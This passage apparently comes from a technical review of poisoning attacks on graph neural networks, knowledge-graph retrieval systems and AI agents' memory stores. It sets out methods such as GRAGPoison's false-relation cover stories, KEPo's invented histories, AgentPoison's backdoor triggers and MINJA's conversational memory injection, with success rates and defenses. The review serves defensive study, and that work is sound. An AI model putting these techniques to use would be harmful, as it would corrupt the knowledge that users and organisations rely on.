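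Even these results may overstate how well the defenses work, since a better attack could always do more damage. Only a certificate, a proof that covers every edit within a set limit, can guarantee a minimum level of robustness for a model.

*GPromptShield* (November 2026) still attributed most defenses' failures to this same weakness, their reliance on a few hand-picked properties. It describes training a detector on artificially generated false edges instead, so that nobody has to choose the property in advance. The detector still depends on how well the generated edges represent those of a new attacker.

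Attacks can also look stronger than they are. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran about 453,000 experiments with seven attacks on six graphs. They tuned each model as a real developer would and chose targets with many links as well as few. Limited to changing one edge, the best attack made an undefended GNN mislabel 32% of the targets on a version of Cora when the edit came after training, and 33% when it came before. Nettack (2018) did about as well as GOttack (2025).

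Nodes with many links were much harder to attack. Across three citation graphs, error rates on these nodes ranged from 5% to 28% without any defense. Earlier studies mostly chose targets the way Nettack did, which can leave out such nodes, so those studies probably overstated the danger to them.

Ngo and colleagues also tried a crude attack that uses no optimization and picks edges using only the nodes' degrees and features. Against defended models on the citation graphs, it did the most damage in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. This may be because the more sophisticated attacks mostly exploit weaknesses that the defenses already cover.

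GNNGuard performed best on the citation graphs, holding one-edge attacks to an average error rate of 5% to 6%. This is consistent with Mujkanovic and colleagues' findings, because Ngo and colleagues deliberately left out attacks designed to get around a particular defense. GNNGuard also achieved a perfect score on Chameleon, a graph in which linked nodes usually have different labels, but it did so by deleting every edge. This makes the model immune to changes in the graph but unable to learn anything from it.

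### Poisoning the embeddings of a knowledge graph

The graphs so far have one kind of edge. Knowledge graphs have many, and models that learn from them often solve a different problem, called link prediction, which is to guess triples that nobody has entered. The usual method gives every entity and relation an embedding, chosen so that true triples follow a simple rule. In a model called TransE, the rule for a triple $(h, r, t)$ is

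$$\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{r} \approx \mathbf{t}$$

If Harrow Castings is at (1, 2) and the relation *supplies* is (3, 0), the model predicts that Harrow's customers are near (4, 2). If an attacker moves Harrow to (1, 5), the predicted point shifts to (4, 5), so the model rates Harrow's real customers as implausible and some other firms as likely.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, showed how to move an entity this way by changing the triples that the model trains on. Let $f$ be the model's plausibility score. The attacker uses its gradient to find the shift $\epsilon^*$ in the entity's embedding $\mathbf{e}$ that would lower the target triple's score fastest. Each triple that the attacker could add then gets a score of its own:

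$$\eta^+ = \lambda_2\, f(\mathbf{e}+\epsilon^*, \mathbf{r}, \mathbf{t}) - \lambda_3\, f(\mathbf{e}, \mathbf{r}, \mathbf{t})$$

The constants $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ weight the two terms. A triple scores high if it fits the position where the attacker wants the entity but not the entity's current position, so training on that triple moves the entity toward the position the attacker wants. For deletions, the attacker does the reverse and removes triples that keep the entity where it is.

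The attack moves entities because relations are much harder to move. Freebase, a large public knowledge graph, had over 30 million entities but only 1,345 types of relation, so each relation appears in very many triples.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also describe an indirect version, which edits triples about entities several steps away so that training spreads the effect to the target. Someone who checked every triple about Harrow would find nothing wrong. In tests on subsets of Freebase and WordNet, a database of English words, a few edits per target sharply worsened the model's predictions.

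In later work, *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*, Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) chose their edits more selectively. They used tools for explaining a model's predictions to find the training triples that most influenced a prediction, then deleted those triples or added copies with one entity replaced. They measured the damage by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the right answer and equals 1 when the right answer always comes first. The drop in this score was up to 62% larger than with earlier attacks.

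The same team's *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (2021) attacks a true fact indirectly, by making the model more confident in a decoy, a false fact that competes with it. Suppose Harrow is a partner of firm F, and the decoy is that Harrow is a partner of firm G. Partnership is symmetric, so an attacker can add the triple (G, *partner of*, Harrow) and let the model infer the decoy. Other versions use inverse relations, such as *supplies* and *buys from*, or composition, in which two triples in sequence imply a third. Attacks based on symmetry worked on all four models and both datasets tested.

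### ROAR and questions with several steps

Some systems use embeddings to answer questions that combine several relations. A security analyst might ask how to stop the malware that targets BusyBox, a software package found in many small devices, and launches denial-of-service attacks. The system starts from the embeddings of BusyBox and the attack type, applies a learned transformation for each relation, and intersects the results to find the malware. One more transformation gives a point near the recommended remedy. This method works even when triples are missing, but the answer depends on where training placed the entities.

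*On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) presents ROAR, a method for attacking systems that answer queries by reasoning over a knowledge graph. The attacker can plant false facts in sources that the graph's operators collect, such as public threat reports. The attacker can also plant bait that ends up in the query. For example, a malware author might add extra behavior to a program so that an analyst notices it and includes it in the query.

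To choose false facts, the attacker first builds a stand-in system from a partial copy of the graph. The attacker then looks for embeddings $\phi$ of the entities near the targeted pattern that minimize

$$\ell(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{q\in Q^*}\,\Delta\big(\psi(q;\phi),\,\phi_{a^*}\big) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{q\notin Q^*}\,\Delta\big(\psi(q;\phi),\,\phi_{[q]}\big)$$

Here $\psi(q;\phi)$ is the point the system computes for question $q$, and $\Delta$ is a distance. The first term moves the points for the targeted questions $Q^*$ toward the attacker's answer $a^*$. The second keeps the points for all other questions near their correct answers $[q]$, so that users see nothing odd. Finally, the attacker searches for triples that would produce roughly those embeddings, using only relations that already occur between entities of the same types.

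Xi and colleagues tested ROAR on a graph of security threats with about 1 million facts, a medical graph with 5.6 million, and subsets of Freebase and WordNet. The attacker's partial copy held 70% of the facts in the security graph and 50% of those in the others. The table shows how often the attacker's chosen answer appeared among the system's top five.

| Question about | No attack | False facts | Bait | Both |
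|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerability | 5% | 55% | 63% | 71% |
| Fix for a vulnerability | 4% | 59% | 70% | 72% |
| Diagnosis | 2% | 37% | 42% | 52% |
| Treatment | 10% | 86% | 94% | 97% |
| Freebase | 0% | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| WordNet | 0% | 50% | 85% | 86% |

A place in the top five is a lenient criterion. For diagnoses, the combined attack's answer had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.43, so it was often not the first suggestion a doctor would see. Still, the attack needed only 50 to 100 false facts and one or two pieces of bait to come close to its best results. It was also hard to notice, because accuracy on other questions fell by at most 5 percentage points. Planting 200 false facts sometimes worked less well, possibly because they interfered with one another.

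ROAR was less able to mislead the model on questions whose answers had to satisfy more conditions at once, much as more partners would have made firm A harder to attack. It also became much weaker when the attacker's copy held less than about half of the real security graph, or 30% of the others.

Xi and colleagues tried removing the facts that fit their surroundings worst. Raising the share removed from 10% to 30% cut the success of false facts by 23 points on vulnerability questions. But removing 30% also lowered the system's accuracy on ordinary vulnerability questions from 100% to 72%.

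### What carries over to an agent's store

Li and colleagues point out that a GNN and a RAG system both combine an input with a set of retrieved items, which are the node's neighbors in a GNN and the top-k passages in RAG. This similarity may explain why poorly connected nodes are easier to attack. If a firm has only one partner, or a question has only one relevant passage, a single forgery makes up half of the retrieved items. The analogy is limited because a GNN takes in however many neighbors a node has, while RAG usually fetches a fixed number of passages.

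The attackers' access carries over less well. Most of them can see all or much of the graph and can add or delete any edge. Someone who can only submit a supplier form or publish a document usually can't delete anything, so they can't use attacks that rely on removing influential triples. ROAR's attacker is more realistic because the false facts enter through public reports. But a private supplier graph may share too little with public sources for the attacker to build a useful copy.

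Attacks that work by spoiling training, such as Metattack, wouldn't affect a language model that only looks up triples, because lookups don't change its weights. They would matter if the firm regularly retrained an embedding model on its supplier graph to fill in missing links, since every supplier who could write a triple would then be adding to the training data.

Some agents' systems use both a GNN and a language model. In GNN-RAG, software gathers triples around the entities in a question, a GNN picks likely answers from them, and a language model writes the reply. Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA*, attacked this system by rewording the questions, without editing the graph. They reversed the order of the steps, for instance, while keeping the correct answer the same. Accuracy on ComplexWebQuestions, a set of questions that take two to four steps, fell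 from 52.9% to 0.68%.

The GNN caused little of the drop in accuracy. When the researchers gave it the triples gathered for the original wording, it answered the reworded questions with 52.76% accuracy. Of the sets of triples gathered for the new wording, 74% contained the correct answer, but the GNN couldn't reach it by the path the question described. Another system, which gathers triples by matching patterns, kept nearly all of its accuracy. A more robust GNN would therefore help little in a pipeline like GNN-RAG if the step that selects its triples remained fragile.

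The largest difference is how the final model reads the evidence. A GNN combines the numbers from a node's neighbors by a fixed formula, so an attacker with a good copy of the model can calculate how far one more edge will move the result. A language model reads triples as text. It might flag that Harrow Castings has two account numbers and request clarification, or it might use the one that comes first. The number of edits needed to fool a GNN is a poor predictor of which it will do.

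## Attacks on knowledge graphs that language models read

In GraphRAG, a language model builds the graph that the answering model reads, so a false claim in a document affects an answer only if the first model adds it to the graph and the second uses it. This hinders attacks that work well on plain RAG. But many answers can depend on the same relation, so a false claim that enters the graph can affect more questions than a planted passage usually does.

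### How GraphRAG builds and searches its graph

Microsoft's GraphRAG prepares its graph before anyone asks a question. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, describe the steps. The software cuts the corpus into chunks $c_1, \dots, c_m$. A language model reads each chunk and extracts its entities and relations, which form a small graph. The software then merges the small graphs into one:

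$$G = \bigcup_{i=1}^{m} f_{\text{extract}}(c_i)$$

Next, a clustering algorithm divides the merged graph into communities, which are groups of closely connected entities, and a language model summarizes each community.

Suppose a letter gives Harrow Castings' account as 2210, and an old invoice records a payment to the same account. The letter yields the triple (Harrow Castings, *has account*, account 2210) and the invoice yields (invoice 118, *paid to*, account 2210). Merging joins the two triples at account 2210. If another letter mentions only "the foundry", the model must link this to Harrow Castings. Otherwise the foundry becomes a separate entity, and the graph doesn't connect it to Harrow Castings.

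Entities and relations in GraphRAG also have descriptions in ordinary language, which the answering model reads. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how the system selects them. Local search, which suits specific questions, picks the entities whose descriptions most resemble the question and then collects their relations. It ranks relations between two picked entities above those that involve only one, and within each group it ranks relations higher if their entities have more links. The model also receives summaries of the communities that contain the most picked entities, along with some of the original chunks.

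Global search relies on the community summaries and suits questions about the whole corpus. The purchasing agent would use local search to look up Harrow's account. LightRAG, a lighter open-source system, offers similar modes and can combine the graph with an ordinary search for chunks.

### Why ordinary poison works less well

Liang and colleagues tested the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, which joins a copy of the question to a false answer, on plain RAG and GraphRAG. They used four sets of about 300 questions, most of which took two steps to answer. One set came from MuSiQue, a public collection of multi-step questions. The table's last column shows GRAGPoison, an attack the same researchers designed for GraphRAG.

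| Questions | PoisonedRAG on plain RAG | PoisonedRAG on GraphRAG | GRAGPoison on GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 88.4% | 57.6% | 89.2% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 76.1% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 75.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 96.4% |

Liang and colleagues give two reasons for PoisonedRAG's lower success on GraphRAG. The model that extracts the graph may leave out the false claim, especially when it also reads genuine text on the same subject. If the claim does enter the graph, the ranking favors relations whose entities have many links, which a newly invented fact lacks.

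Their example is a question about how to mitigate the Stuxnet malware. The correct answer requires the triples (Stuxnet, *uses*, DLL Injection) and (DLL Injection, *mitigated by*, Behavior Prevention on Endpoint). DLL injection, a way of running malicious code inside another program, has many links because other malware uses it too. PoisonedRAG instead links Stuxnet directly to a false remedy, such as user training. If that remedy has few other links in the graph, the genuine relation outranks it. Similarly, account 2210 might have links to dozens of Harrow's invoices, while account 9934 has a link only to the forged notice.

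The rates in the table count every wrong answer, including mistakes the system would have made without an attack. Liang and colleagues also report a stricter test, in which the answer has to match the one the attacker chose. PoisonedRAG's rates on that test are identical to the decimal to its rates in the table, which suggests that the researchers did not measure the two separately.

### One false relation for many questions

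GRAGPoison attacks a step in the reasoning instead of the answer itself. For example, questions about how to mitigate Stuxnet and how to detect it both depend on which technique Stuxnet uses, which is DLL injection. If the poisoned graph records that Stuxnet now uses process hollowing instead, both answers will be wrong.

The attacker has a list of target questions but can't see the graph. A language model breaks each question into steps and guesses which relations the answer depends on. The attacker picks the relation that the most questions share, crosses those questions off the list, and repeats until none are left. When GPT-4o wrote the poison, each false relation affected an average of 2.3 to 3.4 questions.

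For each chosen relation, the attacker describes a false one in almost the same words, replacing only one entity, so the description resembles all the questions that depend on the original relation. The attacker also writes a cover story in which the new fact replaced the old one at a later date, and gives a reason for the change. The attacker then adds supporting entities and links them to both ends of the false relation. In the example, the attacker adds a way of detecting process hollowing and links it to both process hollowing and Stuxnet. These links raise the false relation's rank and help place its entities in a community that the system will retrieve.

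Tests of GRAGPoison's separate parts support both explanations for PoisonedRAG's weakness. Adding three supporting entities raised GRAGPoison's success by 40% to 60%, as expected if well-connected entities have an advantage. Spreading the planted texts over different chunks, which gives the extraction model more chances to pick up the false relation, added about 4 percentage points.

The attack also worked better when it explained why the false fact differed from the original. Without the claim that the false fact was more recent, success fell by an average of 18 points, and by 33 on the cybersecurity questions. Without a reason for the change, it fell by 12 points. A larger corpus offered little protection. The attack succeeded 92.5% of the time with a quarter of the MuSiQue corpus and 89.2% with all of it.

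Liang and colleagues claim in their introduction that GRAGPoison needs 68% less poison text than PoisonedRAG, but their tables show a smaller reduction. Per question, GRAGPoison used 16% to 32% less text when GPT-4o wrote the poison, and 37% to 58% less when Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, wrote it. The 68% figure may be a mistake, because GRAGPoison used 68% as much text as PoisonedRAG on the geography questions (104.7 tokens per question versus 154.2).

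When the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, GRAGPoison used 12% to 13% more text than PoisonedRAG on two of the four sets and 5% to 7% less on the other two. Any saving depends on the target questions sharing relations. For a single question, GRAGPoison would probably need more text than PoisonedRAG, because by default it plants at least eight short texts per relation, while PoisonedRAG plants five per question.

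### An invented history

*KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), short for Knowledge Evolution Poison, develops the idea of a cover story further. The attacker first asks the target system the question and notes its genuine answer. A language model then writes a dated history that runs from an invented origin to the genuine fact, and then through invented later events to the false one, which carries the date of the attack.

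A history of this kind for Harrow would mention both the genuine account, 2210, and the false one, 9934. Mentioning the genuine account lets the extraction model attach the false one to a well-connected part of the graph. The order of events also makes the answering model more likely to treat account 9934 as current.

Chen and colleagues justify this design with conditional perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text $Y$ is to a language model that has already read $X$:

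$$\text{C-PPL}(Y \mid X) = p(Y \mid X)^{-1/|Y|}$$

Here $|Y|$ is the number of tokens in $Y$, so the measure averages the surprise over the whole text. Suppose a 20-token false claim has a probability of $10^{-20}$ given the genuine fact. Its perplexity is 10. Now suppose a 20-token history comes before it. If the history also has a probability of $10^{-20}$ but makes the false claim almost certain to follow, the perplexity of all 40 tokens is $10^{20/40}$, or about 3.2.

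In this example, the history is no more believable than the bare claim. Perplexity falls only because the average now covers more tokens. Chen and colleagues assume that a history is also more predictable than a bare claim, but they don't measure this. Their experiments are better evidence that histories work. In LightRAG's local search, KEPo succeeded on 63.3% of a set of questions about stories, but on only 36.6% when it left out the events on either side of the genuine fact.

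The researchers compared KEPo with earlier attacks on plain RAG, two graph systems with separate search modes, and HippoRAG 2, which uses a graph as a form of long-term memory. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each output supported the attacker's chosen answer. The table gives the average success rate over three sets of questions.

| System | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | GRAGPoison | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
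| Plain RAG | 79.8% | 79.9% | 79.5% | 79.8% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 52.4% | 46.9% | 61.7% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 57.8% | 49.1% | 65.3% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1% | 54.1% | 53.8% | 72.2% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7% | 18.7% | 10.7% | 31.7% |

All four attacks were equally successful on plain RAG. GraphRAG's local search halved PoisonedRAG's success rate but lowered KEPo's by less than 8 points. CorruptRAG did at least as well as GRAGPoison on every graph system, although it was designed for plain RAG. CorruptRAG presents the correct answer as outdated, so a convincing claim to be more recent may matter more than a detailed plan for exploiting the graph.

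Global search was much harder to poison. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of planted text, which can't easily dominate the summary of a whole community. They also tried linking the poison for several target questions into one large false community, but this improved KEPo's average success on GraphRAG by only about 1 point.

### Changing a few words in trusted documents

GRAGPoison and KEPo add new text. Wen and colleagues instead consider an attacker who makes small edits to existing sources, such as a Wikipedia article that the system is about to index. Their targeted attack, TKPA, aims to change the answer to a specific question. It starts by scoring every community that contains an entity from the question:

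$$V = \frac{(1+D)(1+C)}{\log(1+T)}$$

$D$ measures how many links the entity has within the community, $C$ measures how often the shortest paths between other entities run through it, and $T$ is the length of the community's summary. A high score means that the entity has a lot of influence in the community and the attacker has little text to outweigh. The attacker then ranks the source chunks for the entity and its neighbors by their importance in the graph, their relevance to the question and their emotional tone, and has a language model rewrite the top few.

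In tests on the text of *The Little Prince* and two Wikipedia articles about financial crises, TKPA produced the intended false answer for 90% to 93% of questions, compared with 69% to 72% for PoisonedRAG. TKPA's success rate was 56% when one chunk of text was edited and 91% when three were.

Wen and colleagues state that the attacker has no access to the finished graph, but computing TKPA's scores requires a finished graph. As with ROAR, the attacker would first have to build a copy from public sources.

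Their other attack, UKPA, is meant to damage answers in general. It targets the words that the extraction model uses to link passages about the same thing, mainly pronouns and phrases such as "the foundry". The attacker has a language model write slightly vaguer versions of each chunk, then chooses the version that most changes the extracted entities and relations while staying close to the original meaning. Each edit looks harmless, but an entity that should be one node can split into several, which breaks the chains that multi-step questions follow.

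The UKPA attack changed 60 words in a Wikipedia article on the Russo-Ukrainian War, less than 0.05% of the text by the researchers' count. Accuracy fell from 95% to 50% on GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% on LightRAG. Replacing words with synonyms, without regard to what the original words referred to, lowered accuracy only to 85% on both systems.

Wen and colleagues wrote only 20 to 30 questions per document, so the drop on GraphRAG is 9 to 14 questions. They also report that only 28% of the article's original relations survived in GraphRAG's graph after the attack. This is hard to interpret without a second graph built from the unedited article, because a language model may extract somewhat different relations each time. They may also have understated the share of the text they changed. They give the length of *The Little Prince* as 94,496 words, but the English translation has roughly 17,000,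 so they may have counted characters. Even at 17,000 words, UKPA would have changed well under 1% of the book.

Either way, an attacker's edits would have to survive until the system next indexes the source. This is more likely on a neglected wiki page than on a closely watched Wikipedia article.

### Adding and deleting triples directly

Some graphs accept triples directly, such as Wikidata, which anyone can edit. *RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can read such a graph and add a few triples but can't delete any. To avoid suspicion, the attacker uses only entities and relations already in the graph.

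For each question, a language model generates five plausible wrong answers. Another model, trained on knowledge graphs, predicts the sequence of relations that a system would probably follow to reach the right answer. The attacker follows this sequence to its last step and adds a triple that leads to a wrong answer. For example, a false link between Manchester and England can make a system answer "United Kingdom" when asked which country *Manchester by the Sea*, which is set in Massachusetts, was filmed in.

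The attacker could add up to 20 triples per question, to a graph that held about 4,200 triples around each one. Zhao and colleagues measured the damage with F1, which combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it gives. On WebQSP, a set of questions that take one or two steps to answer, the F1 of a system called RoG fell from 70.3 to 38.1. The F1 of three other systems fell by between 6 and 17 points. Adding the same number of random triples lowered RoG's F1 by only 3 points.

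RoG is probably a special case, because the attacker used RoG's own publicly available model to predict its reasoning. The attack added wrong answers more often than it removed right ones. After the attack, RoG included at least one correct answer for 76% of questions, down from 86%, but gave exactly the right set of answers for only 9%, down from 46%.

In tests on RoG and another system, SubgraphRAG, the search returned at least one of the false triples for over 90% of questions. But on a more difficult set of questions, SubgraphRAG's answering model used the false answers in only about half of the cases where the search had retrieved them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that splitting the work between two models can make a system more robust. In GCR, the most robust of the high-scoring systems, a specialist model proposes answers and a general one chooses among them, and its F1 fell by only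 7 points.

In *GraphRAG-LTM*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that deletes bridge triples, which connect the main entities of different documents and so help a system move from one document to the next. This attacker needs much more access than the others, because the deletions happen in the small graph that the system assembles for each question. The attacker would realistically have to be an insider or someone who had broken into the software.

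Most of the damage in the experiments came from rewording the question so that the right chunks ranked lower. The table shows the F1 of the answers, averaged over three sets of questions and three retrievers.

| Language model | No attack | Reworded question | Reworded question and deleted triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 30.8 | 14.7 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.4 | 15.0 | 14.1 |

When the question had already been reworded, deleting 5% of the triples lowered answer quality by less than 1 further point. Without rewording, deletion lowered F1 from 55.8 to 52.8 in one setting. In some cases, deletion had a larger effect on how well the system found the supporting facts. Rewording a question without knowledge of the retriever's parameters lowered F1 for supporting facts only from 38.3 to 37.9, but adding the deletions lowered it to 31.3. Tang and colleagues think that the graph normally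 helps a system recover from a poor initial search, and that deleting the bridging triples prevents this.

The more damaging part of the attack is hard to carry out against someone else because the attacker would have to change the victim's question. An insider who could alter both the questions and the graph might find it simpler to change the answers.

### Whether a graph is safer than plain text

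The two studies that ran PoisonedRAG on systems with and without a graph both found that the attack succeeded less often with a graph. On MuSiQue, its success rate fell from 88% to 58% in Liang and colleagues' study and from 84% to 54% in Chen and colleagues' study. But most of this protection disappears when the attacker designs the poison for a graph, just as some defenses for graph neural networks failed once attackers took them into account.

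Yingyan He's master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (November 2026), tests a related claim, that attacks on the graph are more effective than attacks on the text. The thesis uses a single LightRAG system built from official guidance on UK building regulations. Both attacks used the same corpus, 150 questions and scoring rule, with a limit of five planted passages per question. An attack succeeded if, in at least two of three runs, the answer contained the attacker's value, left out the correct one and was not a refusal.

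Text poison in the style of PoisonedRAG succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions, and graph poison in the style of GRAGPoison succeeded on 22. Before the experiments, the thesis had predicted that graph poison would succeed more often.

However, the graph attack was a weakened version of GRAGPoison. To isolate the effect of the graph, it left out the claim that the false fact was more recent, which was the most valuable part of GRAGPoison's cover story. A small separate test suggests that this claim would have helped. After invented amendments to three regulations were planted, the system repeated them in all 18 of its answers, though often alongside the correct value. The graph attack also could not be constructed for seven questions, which counted as failures.

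The thesis therefore gives little reason to think graph attacks are weaker in general, and it undermines the idea that the graph keeps poisoned text from reaching the model. With just one planted passage per question, the system cited that passage in every answer. LightRAG was fetching chunks of text as well as searching the graph, so a false claim could reach the model without first being extracted into the graph. Five passages worked better than one because they made up a larger share of the evidence, which still included the genuine passages.

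The scoring rule explains much of the apparent gap between the thesis and earlier work. The thesis reports a success rate of 22%, while Liang and colleagues reported 57% to 63% for PoisonedRAG on LightRAG. Their measure is closer to the share of answers in the thesis that lacked the correct value, which was about 61%.

A graph offers some protection against an attacker who plants ordinary text without knowing that the system uses a graph, but much less against one who knows, at least for the specific questions that local search handles. A graph also creates a risk that plain RAG doesn't have, because a few edits to trusted documents can disrupt how the graph connects them.

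### Defenses tried on graphs

Most defenses borrowed from plain RAG had little effect on these attacks. Rewording the user's question, which can defeat poison that copies the question, lowered GRAGPoison's success rate by at most 3 points and KEPo's by less than 1. Both attacks rely on facts in the graph, which stay the same when the question is reworded. Letting the model draw on its own knowledge lowered GRAGPoison's success rate by 1 to 6 points.

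Liang and colleagues also generated three answers to each question and looked for disagreements in the reasoning. This caught about 10% of successful attacks on the geography and medical questions but was ineffective on the cybersecurity ones. A perplexity filter was hardly better than chance at recognizing poison written by GPT-4o. When set to catch 80% of the poison written by Llama 3.1 8B, it wrongly flagged 60% of the clean text. Wen and colleagues found that a perplexity filter and a language model used as a detector each caught at most 12% of TKPA's and UKPA's edits.

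Labeling sources by trustworthiness worked better. When Liang and colleagues marked clean passages as 5 out of 5 and planted ones as 3 out of 5, GRAGPoison's success rate on MuSiQue fell from 89.2% to 45.7%. The defense requires the operator to know in advance which sources to doubt.

Yingyan He tested three defenses, separately and in every combination, against the graph attack. One discards retrieved chunks that don't come from a list of official documents. Another compares numbers in the graph with a table of correct values and deletes relations that contradict it. The third uses a language model to check whether the cited evidence supports each sentence of the answer, and withholds the answer if it doesn't. Six of the seven combinations met the target, which was to at least halve the attack's success rate and bring it to 10% or less.

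The evidence check did this mostly by refusing to answer. Combinations that included it refused 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions and reduced accuracy on clean data by up to 74 points. In the main experiment, the check never identified a contradiction, only answers it couldn't confirm. The table of correct values covered 74 of the 150 questions, and building a complete one would mean answering every question in advance.

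The list of official documents caused no measurable loss of accuracy in the main setup, although a variant that treated the graph differently lost 32 points. When a follow-up test left a genuine amendment off the list, the filter withheld the amendment's chunks, but its wording still reached the model in 14 of the 16 cases where this could be measured. The wording came through the descriptions of entities and relations, which didn't record their source documents. Poisoned text can reach the model the same way. To keep a forged notice about Harrow out of such a system, the firm has to reject it before indexing, because the filter can't recognize the notice once its claims are part of the graph.

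## Planting and spreading false memories

When the purchasing agent noted Harrow's supposed change of account, it saved to its own memory a false claim that outlasted the session. If the agent then pays account 9934 and records the payment as successful, it has a second memory that seems to confirm the first.

Many memory systems shorten, reword or discard text before saving it, so poisoned text that works in a document folder may not work in memory.

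### Writing to the store directly

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can add records to the agent's memory store. Each record pairs a past request with the agent's response, and when a new request arrives, the agent uses the most similar records as examples. The attacker adds a few records whose requests contain a short string of words, called a trigger, and whose responses contain a harmful action.

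The trigger $t$ has to bring up the planted records whatever else the request contains. The attack searches for a trigger that minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{N|\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\|E(q\oplus t)-c_n\| \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\|E(q\oplus t)-\bar{E}(t)\|$$

Here $E$ is the encoder, $\mathcal{Q}$ is a sample of ordinary requests, and $q\oplus t$ is a request with the trigger added. The points $c_1,\dots,c_N$ are the centers of the clusters that ordinary requests form. The first term pushes triggered requests away from those clusters, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, pulls them toward their own average, $\bar{E}(t)$. Triggered requests end up in a small region where the planted records are their nearest neighbors. Requests without the trigger stay outside that region, so they get normal results.

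AgentPoison tested planted records on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a healthcare agent. Searches returned only planted records for 81.2% of triggered requests, and the intended harm, such as a collision, followed in 62.6%. The paper's usual success figure of above 80% therefore refers to retrieval rather than harm. Its other usual figure, under 0.1% of the store poisoned, is correct for the driving agent (20 records among 23,000) and the question-answering agent (4 among 10,000), but the healthcare agent had 2 among about 700, or nearly 0.3%.

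Even the 62.6% may include harm that the poison didn't cause. In one setup with Llama 3, the healthcare agent retrieved only poison every time. It took the attacker's planned action in 21.5% of cases, yet Chen and colleagues counted the final harm in 65.6%. Without any attack, that agent handled only 37.7% of requests correctly.

The attacker also needs the victim's request to contain the trigger, which few people would type by chance.

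### Poisoning by conversation

In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) developed MINJA, an attack that works without a trigger. It requires only that the attacker and other users share the agent's memory.

Suppose the attacker wants questions about Harrow Castings to bring up another supplier's details. The attacker asks an ordinary question about Harrow and adds a note claiming that Harrow's records have moved to the other supplier's file. The agent follows the note in its reasoning and saves the question along with that reasoning. The attacker then repeats the question with less and less of the note. The agent keeps using the other supplier's file because it retrieves its own earlier records and imitates them. Eventually the memory holds an ordinary question about Harrow followed by reasoning that leads to the wrong file. When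 a colleague asks about Harrow, the agent is likely to retrieve that record.

In tests on three agents, the attacker's questions produced the false reasoning 98.2% of the time. Other users' questions then led to the same false reasoning 76.8% of the time on average, ranging from 57% for swapping patients in a hospital database to 99% for swapping products in an online shop.

In most of these tests, Dong and colleagues started with only four records or none in memory, then mixed 15 attack questions with 50 ordinary ones. Raising the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success rate on patient records from 69% to 31%, but the rate stayed above 80% for medications and shopping. Heavy ordinary use of a shared memory may therefore offer some protection, but not for every task.

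### Poison in what the agent reads

Most outsiders can only put text where an agent will read it. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, did this by emailing AI personal assistants. In one example, an email claims that a colleague has a new address, and the assistant later sends the colleague's mail there. Across five agents and four models, the assistants stored the poison about 98% of the time, and it took effect about 60% of the time.

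The wording of the text matters, and so does the agent's design. Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 cases that covers six classes of attack:

- An explicit command tells the agent to remember something.
- A conditional command tells the agent to save something once the user gives a common reply, such as "yes".
- A repeated claim appears so often that the agent keeps it when summarizing the session.
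- A plausible fact, such as a false company policy, contains no command but looks worth saving.
- A false precedent imitates the agent's own record of a task that went well.
- A poisoned procedure leads the agent through a task with a harmful step, which the agent then saves as a method for similar tasks.

The ASR here is the share of cases in which the agent stored the poison. The benchmark also measures the share of stored entries that influenced the agent's response to a related request in a later session. Multiplying the two gives the share of all cases in which the attack worked from start to finish. The table shows this for two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes.

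| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: stored and acted on | Hermes: stored | Hermes: stored and acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.3% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | 67.9% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| Repeated claim | 45.1% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 59.5% |
| Plausible fact | 8.3% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27.2% |
| False precedent | 31.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| Poisoned procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 36.0% |
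| Average | 34.3% | 5.3% | 66.7% | 42.7% |

The average ASR across the two agents is 50.46%, but this average doesn't describe either one well. Attacks on Hermes worked from start to finish about eight times as often as attacks on OpenClaw. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap must come from how they handle memory. Hermes saves memories more freely and loads them at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves a memory only if it decides to search for one.

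### Surviving extraction and rewriting

Memory systems such as Mem0 use a language model to extract whatever seems worth keeping and reword it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *MemPoison* that this step defeats most older attacks. The extraction model may discard AgentPoison's trigger as noise, save it separately from the false claim, or reword it so it no longer matches the victim's request. It may also break up the chain of reasoning that MINJA depends on.

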